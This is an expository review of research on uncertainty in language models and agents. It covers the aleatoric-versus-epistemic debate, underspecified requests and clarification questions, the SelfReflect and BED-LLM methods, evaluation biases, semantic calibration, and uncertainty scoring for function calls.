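This deals with all three examples. Both coin learners start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss. If only two coins are possible, one extra toss reveals which it is and the uncertainty drops to 0. For the learner with the uniform belief, one toss moves the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, and 0.92 bits remain. Even endless tosses would leave 0.72 bits on average. These numbers match the disagreement measure as long as the learner's beliefs are sound, while counting the remaining models measures something different. The straight line's error is reducible if the learning method can switch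 to a curve, and the chatbot's uncertainty is reducible if its policy lets it ask questions.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also interpret the benchmark differently. With limited data, the two entropy terms only estimate how much uncertainty more data could and could not remove, and these estimates can be far off. The high correlations would then result from poor estimation and would not count against the distinction. Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate this objection and cite Gruber and colleagues, who found that even a simple linear model's prediction interval does not split into aleatoric and epistemic parts that add up to the whole. That result rules out an additive split, but not the decision-theoretic one.

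The decision-theoretic account's exact split requires infinite data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues advise practitioners to play down the split and estimate how much the next few observations would help. This is close to Kirchhof's advice to start from the task. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) revises their account by making the comparison with outside evidence part of the risk itself instead of a separate step.

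Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, keeps the old terms but divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. In his example, all training data come from place A, where the labels are random coin flips, but the model has to predict a label at place B, where a hidden bit determines every label. Under the standard formula, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. No amount of data from A reduces it, but one observation at B removes it. Young uses this example to prove that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with its usual definition. He cites the blog post as an informal treatment of such paradoxes.

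The distinction also fits chatbots, although Young's theorem is not about them. A chatbot can learn which country a user has in mind by asking one question, but not from more web text.

### Finding out what the user wants

The second half of the position paper proposes three research directions. The first concerns what Kirchhof and colleagues call *underspecification uncertainty*, which arises because the user has not fully stated the task or its context. A classifier has one fixed task. A chatbot has to infer its task from the conversation $x$, so its next word $y$ depends on all the tasks $t$ that the user might have in mind:

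$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid x)\, P(y \mid t)$$

Suppose a user pastes in a German letter without comment. The user is equally likely to want a translation or a reply, and the chatbot has only one possible first word for each. If those words differ, the first word carries 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it about the task. The arithmetic is the same as for the two coins, so the disagreement measure would classify this uncertainty as epistemic, although no further training could reveal what this user wants. Kirchhof and colleagues count it as neither aleatoric nor epistemic. Their formula describes the problem but gives no method for the hard part, which is listing the possible tasks and estimating their probabilities.

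The Harry Potter example has a clear task but lacks context. Min and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

The second proposal, *interactive learning*, means asking follow-up questions to answer the current request better. It resembles active learning, in which a model chooses which data to have labelled, but it serves only the present conversation rather than improving the model for future inputs. It also relies on a person who may not know the answer or may lose patience. An agent can go wrong by asking too much, covering every possibility in one long and vague answer, or silently filling the gaps with its own assumptions. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest estimating how much information each question would provide, an idea that Kirchhof later pursued at Apple in BED-LLM. They also expect follow-up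 questions to help people who find it hard to write a precise request, such as young students.

For standardised exchanges, such as a customer service agent filling in a form, Kirchhof and colleagues accept that a model could learn when to ask questions from records of past conversations, without new research. But they worry that a model trained this way may ask a routine question even after the user has already answered it. They also point out that the recorded conversations may not be good examples to follow.

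In a test the paper cites, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That figure is now out of date. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, adopted the idea of underspecification uncertainty and tested newer models. He removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household. At each step, the agent gave one score for its confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request was. If the second score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. The table shows how often the agents correctly distinguished incomplete requests from complete ones.

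| Model | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 56% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 72% |

The tests differ from the one for GPT-3.5, so the numbers do not measure progress directly. Stronger models have also come out since. All five models beat guessing on the household tasks, where the missing detail was an object or a place. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in only about a tenth of the incomplete ones. It also asked about some requests that Matsnev had left intact, perhaps because even those leave a few preferences open.

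In the household, the separate score for incomplete requests raised F1, which measures how well an agent catches incomplete requests without asking needlessly, by 73% over an agent with a single confidence score. But average task success across all the tests fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to the agents spending part of their reasoning on judging the request instead of carrying it out.

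### Uncertainty in words

The third proposal, *output uncertainty*, concerns how an agent should communicate the uncertainty that remains after it has asked its questions. Kirchhof and colleagues want more than a percentage next to the answer. The agent could name the competing possibilities, indicate which is more likely, explain why it can't decide between them and suggest what would settle the matter. In the Harry Potter example, it could give the dates for two or three countries. In spoken answers, tone of voice could convey some of this information.

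A model's fluent list of possibilities may have little to do with what it would actually answer, because the model could be repeating a list that is common in its training data. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore call for metrics that measure whether a description is as short as possible while covering every likely answer. *SelfReflect*, from Kirchhof's later work at Apple, is one attempt at such a metric.

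Kirchhof and colleagues also concede that numbers are better when the recipient is another program, which can compare a score with a threshold far more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. Matsnev's agent uses a number to decide whether to ask for clarification, and provides a written explanation with it. For human readers, Kirchhof and colleagues expect words to be more useful, partly because some people trust an answer blindly once the stated confidence is high enough. This is a plausible guess, supported by user testimonies but not by an experiment comparing the two forms.

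### What later work on agents has made of the proposals

Most of the 2026 papers on uncertainty in agents accept the diagnosis, and several build on it. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether the source of uncertainty matters. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers ("name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one without the information needed to answer it. They ran sixteen uncertainty methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured how well each method picked out the bad answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

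All sixteen methods did worse when the test included sources of uncertainty besides gaps in the model's knowledge. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single right answer and 0.26 on those with several acceptable ones. This supports the complaint that one number mixes up different problems. Goloburda and colleagues also follow Kirchhof in treating ambiguity in a question as reducible, because the user can clarify it.

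*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to whole tasks, such as booking a flight. Its formula adds up the uncertainty of the user's first request, each action by the agent and each response from the user or a tool. It cites the position paper for the point that interaction can reduce uncertainty, and criticises earlier methods for ignoring this. In tests on simulated customer service tasks, existing scores predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69. In one set of tasks, the agent's uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed attempts than of successful ones, so a falling score does not prove that the agent has learned anything useful.

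A survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, keeps the two old categories and adds three: unreliable tools, errors that build up over many steps, and mistakes that agents pass to each other. The position paper, which is mostly about conversations with one user, barely covers these. Errors that build up are a problem even for an agent that is perfectly calibrated at every step. Suppose an agent has to complete two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps depend on the same guess, and zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

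Lin and colleagues classify underspecified requests as aleatoric uncertainty, which they define as irreducible, but then recommend asking the user for clarification, which reduces it. This is the contradiction that Kirchhof and colleagues described. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also treats ambiguity as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. This classification may do little harm as long as the agent asks for clarification, but it makes the word "irreducible" misleading.

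Work on language models in general is also divided. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for these models, though possibly useful as a conceptual foundation. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) accepts that the boundary depends on the choice of inputs, outputs and candidate models, and instead examines where uncertainty can be observed in a language model. In one of its examples, the same difference between two queries is epistemic from one point of view and aleatoric from another.

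## Experiments on language models at Apple

At Apple, Kirchhof and six co-authors built a metric of the kind the position paper had called for. It checks a model's description of its uncertainty against the answers the model would give, and they applied it to twenty models. ICML listed an early version in 2025 as *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, and the final paper, *SelfReflect*, appeared at ICLR 2026 with Kirchhof as first author.

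### Scoring a summary against the model's own answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word and usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers can estimate how likely the model is to give each answer by asking the question many times and counting. Suppose ten runs of "What is the capital of Australia?" produce Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. A user who asks once sees only one of these cities, whereas a faithful summary of the model's answers would be "Probably Canberra (about 70%), but it could be Sydney."

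*SelfReflect* uses a fill-in-the-blank test to score a sentence that summarizes a model's sampled answers. A second language model receives an answer with one word missing and predicts the word twice, once after reading the sampled answers and once after reading only the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions agree. The score is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the predictions, averaged over many blanks, and lower scores are better. This distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other.

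Here is the Australian example with invented predictions for the blank in "The capital is ___". It assumes that moving a given amount of probability counts the same between any two cities.

| What the second model reads | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Distance from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten sampled answers | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| "Probably Canberra (about 70%), but it could be Sydney" | 68% | 32% | 0% | 0.02 |
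| "Canberra" | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.28 |
| "Canberra or possibly Melbourne" | 65% | 0% | 35% | 0.35 |

The summary that mentions Melbourne scores worst, even though it expresses uncertainty, because the model never answers Melbourne. "Canberra" is correct but still scores poorly, because the metric measures faithfulness to the model, not truth. Real scores are much smaller than these because most words in an answer are easy to guess either way.

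### Does the metric work?

Kirchhof and colleagues first tested *SelfReflect* on pairs of summaries where they knew which was better. It rated the good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and a language model asked to judge the summaries did so in 98.3%. The gap was larger for subtler flaws. When the worse summary was accurate but left out some possibilities or details, *SelfReflect* was right in 93.2% of cases and the language model judge in 47.3%. When the worse summary gave only the most common answer, the figures were 85.3% and 19.4%, so the judge usually rated the summary that left out the uncertainty as better.

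They also compared the metric with human judgments. For 200 trivia questions, raters saw ten sampled answers and chose the better of two summaries, with five raters per comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.69 between *SelfReflect* and the majority of raters, and 0.72 between individual raters.

The metric did less well on multiple-choice questions, where the true distance between the stated and actual percentages is easy to calculate. Its rank correlation with that distance was 0.65 on single questions, compared with 0.76 for the judge. Averaged over the whole dataset, both ranked the types of summary correctly. *SelfReflect* is therefore better suited to comparing methods over thousands of questions than to checking a single answer.

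The metric also ignores length. Fifty sampled answers pasted together would probably score very well but be useless to a reader. The position paper called for descriptions that are both complete and short. The metric measures only completeness, so Kirchhof and colleagues advise reporting length separately.

### Prompting, reasoning and fine-tuning

The main test used 3,000 factual questions from three datasets. The baseline was the model's single most likely answer, with no mention of uncertainty. This baseline is hard to beat because a single answer is the best possible summary when a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did for half of the questions. The table shows scores in thousandths for some of the larger models, with their release years.

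| Model | Single answer | Asked to list possibilities | Reasoning, then a list | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B (2024) | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model (2025) | 93 | not tested | 96 | 85 |

Asking for possibilities generally made the summaries less faithful than a plain answer, and reasoning made most of them even less faithful. The exceptions were a few small models, which improved by one or two thousandths. All four reasoning models did worse when they reasoned about their uncertainty.

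To find out why, Kirchhof and colleagues counted how often Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries named several options. The summaries did so for 85% of the questions where the model's sampled answers differed, but also for 67% of those where they did not. The researchers describe naming several options as nearly independent of whether the answers differed. This is slightly too strong, but a user could learn very little from such a list about whether the model's answers vary. The lists contained the correct answer a little more often than the single answers did (74.1% against 71.3%), so they can be useful even when they don't accurately reflect the sampled answers.

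Fine-tuning did not help either. The team trained Qwen3 8B (2025) on 10,000 good summaries. In some runs, they also trained it to prefer these summaries to single answers. The model's scores improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same dataset, which suggests it had memorised the summaries.

The method that worked was to sample ten or twenty answers from the model and have it summarise them. The summaries did better than a single answer for almost every model. With Qwen2.5 72B, they were about as faithful as summaries people wrote from the same kind of samples (88 against 90). Generating ten samples raised the average generation time from 1.6 to 3.7 seconds.

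These results support the position paper's warning about fluent lists. They also mean that its proposal for output uncertainty would take more computation, since an agent would have to sample several answers before describing its uncertainty. All twenty models date from 2024 or 2025, and far stronger ones have come out since, so prompting may not fail on current models.

### Choosing the most informative question

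Sampling also helps an agent decide what to ask. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) turned the position paper's idea of estimating the value of each follow-up question into a working method, Bayesian experimental design with large language models. Kirchhof is the sixth of the paper's eight authors.

Let $\theta$ be what the agent wants to find out, $x$ a possible question and $y$ the reply. The expected information gain is

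$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(y; x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta; x)]\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the reply is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew $\theta$. Their difference is the same mutual information that one school calls epistemic uncertainty, with possible targets in place of the two coins. The name doesn't matter here, because the agent only uses the quantity to rank questions.

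In the game of 20 Questions, a player has to identify a target from yes-or-no replies. Suppose the agent already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. Each turn then has four steps:

1. The model lists people who fit, checks each one against all earlier replies, and discards those that conflict. The rest get equal probability.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it estimates the probability of "yes" for every remaining person, which gives both terms of the formula.
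4. It asks the question with the largest gain and adds the reply to the history.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the third step with made-up values. "Is this person European?" has a first term of 0.97 bits and a second of 0.17, so the gain is 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a first term of 0.89, but its second term is 0.88 because the model could hardly predict the reply even if given the person's identity. The gain is therefore only 0.01. Earlier methods left out the second term, so they would have rated the two questions as almost equally good.

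The experiments covered six models from 2024 and three sets of 100 targets. On average over all set-ups, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask a good question. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
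| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without discarding conflicting candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The results depend heavily on the checking step, as the last row shows. Without it, GPT-4o kept considering targets that earlier replies had ruled out. When the model chose from the same proposed questions by its own judgement instead of by the formula, its success rate on animals fell from 93% to 70%.

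The gains were smaller in a second task, where the model asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, most clearly when a different model simulated the user. But a language model wrote the replies and gave the ratings in all of these tests, so they provide little evidence about real users.

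*BED-LLM* provides a practical way to list what a user might have in mind, which the position paper lacks, but it crudely assigns every item on the list the same probability. It doesn't address when an agent should stop asking questions and start working, because the games fix the number of questions in advance.

### When answer length passes for uncertainty

An agent that must decide by itself whether to act still needs a numerical measure of its uncertainty. There are many ways to compute one, and choosing among them requires a fair comparison. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) identifies a flaw in the usual comparisons. Kirchhof is the third of its eight authors.

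To compute AUROC, many researchers mark the answers automatically with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Its most common version, the F1 score, averages the share of the reference that the answer covers and the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" gets 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" covers the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so its score is

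$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{6}}{1 + \frac{1}{6}} \approx 0.29$$

With the usual threshold of 0.5, this correct sentence counts as wrong.

A common uncertainty method multiplies the probabilities of all words in an answer and treats a low product as high uncertainty. Longer answers get lower products. If each word has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.95 for a one-word answer and about 0.74 for a six-word answer. The longer answer therefore looks more uncertain, and if it is correct but mistakenly marked wrong, the evaluation counts the low product as a successful detection of an error.

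Random marking errors would do less damage. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.8 is measured as 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the methods stays the same. If the errors and the scores both depend on length, the factor is no longer the same for every method, and a worse method can rank higher.

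Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. When answers were marked with Rouge-L's F1 score or similar measures, counting an answer's words or characters was competitive with more elaborate methods, but it came last when a language model did the marking. The language model's marks also agreed best with those of human annotators, who checked 450 answers. However, using the same model to mark answers and supply uncertainty scores could similarly bias the results in its favour.

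Given this finding, an older ranking based on such word-matching scores is a poor reason to choose one method over another. The finding does not apply directly to the three proposals for agents.

### Calibrated before training as a chatbot

In *SelfReflect*, a good summary reports how often the model gives each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues, with Kirchhof as fifth of six authors, examined whether those frequencies also match the chance that each answer is right. They sampled 50 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. The model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches how often the largest group's answer is right.

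Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text, and nothing in this training mentions confidence in meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how calibration could arise anyway. Suppose a model's largest group has a 70% share on certain questions but is right only 60% of the time. The average training loss for choosing between that group and the rest is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

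If the model lowered the share to 60%, the loss would drop to about 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can detect before its first word that this is a 70% question. The team proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain. The idea that training finds them is a plausible assumption with partial theoretical support.

The results of more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics largely matched the explanation's predictions of where calibration should fail. Models with only the initial training were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many models with further training as assistants were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B (2023), the original and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one trained on preferences between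 answers.

Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated in mathematics, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. Models without assistant training became underconfident when they reasoned this way. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

This is a problem for *SelfReflect*, because the chatbots people use have had assistant training and often reason before answering. If a model is overconfident, even a perfectly faithful summary of it will be overconfident too. Kirchhof and colleagues hope that faithful summaries will become more truthful as larger models fit their training data better, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between a model's accuracy and calibration in the settings where they expected calibration.

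The two papers' results also seem to conflict on what a model can learn to report. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models (2024) to predict the model's own distribution of answers to school mathematics problems. The better an add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was. Fine-tuning failed in *SelfReflect*, but there a model with assistant training had to write full summaries for trivia questions. Some models may have the information even if that kind of fine-tuning does not teach them to put it into words.

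### Deciding whether to run a function call

A function call is a piece of code that a language model writes to make another program do something, such as transfer money or delete a file. Some of these actions can't be undone, so it helps to know how uncertain a call is before running it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026, with Kirchhof as third of eight authors) compares several uncertainty scores on eight models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

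One simple score adds up the negative log probabilities of all the pieces of text (tokens) in a single call:

$$u = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

A more elaborate score, *semantic entropy*, takes ten samples, groups the equivalent ones and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It does well on questions in ordinary language, but for function calls its AUROC on the combined tasks was 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the simple score, and it took about ten times as much computation.

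The reason is that the format leaves little room for variation. The average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to ordinary questions. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B added a year to a request for a sculpture's value, although the function didn't accept one. All the samples repeated the mistake and differed only in details such as quotation marks, so they appeared to agree. The simple score can still reflect the slightly lower probability the model gave the word "year".

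Ye and colleagues then adapted both methods to code. Ignoring the order of a function's arguments when grouping samples raised semantic entropy to 0.74. Counting only the tokens that involve a real choice, such as a function's name or a value, raised the simple score to 0.78. This gain was not statistically significant, but the calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.091. With more varied samples, semantic entropy performed about as well as the simple score, except on tests that included requests no available function could fulfil.

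On the hardest tasks, which required choosing among several functions and calling more than one, refusing the most doubtful 30% of requests raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. About one in seven of the remaining calls was still wrong, which is too many to allow bank transfers without a human check. Larger models may make fewer mistakes, but many of their providers don't reveal the token probabilities that the simple score needs.

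The study supports the position paper's concession that numbers suit programs better than words do. It does not test underspecification uncertainty, because the requests either contained everything needed for a correct call or had no suitable function. The benchmark therefore does not show whether the score would rise when a user leaves out a necessary detail, such as which account the money should come from.
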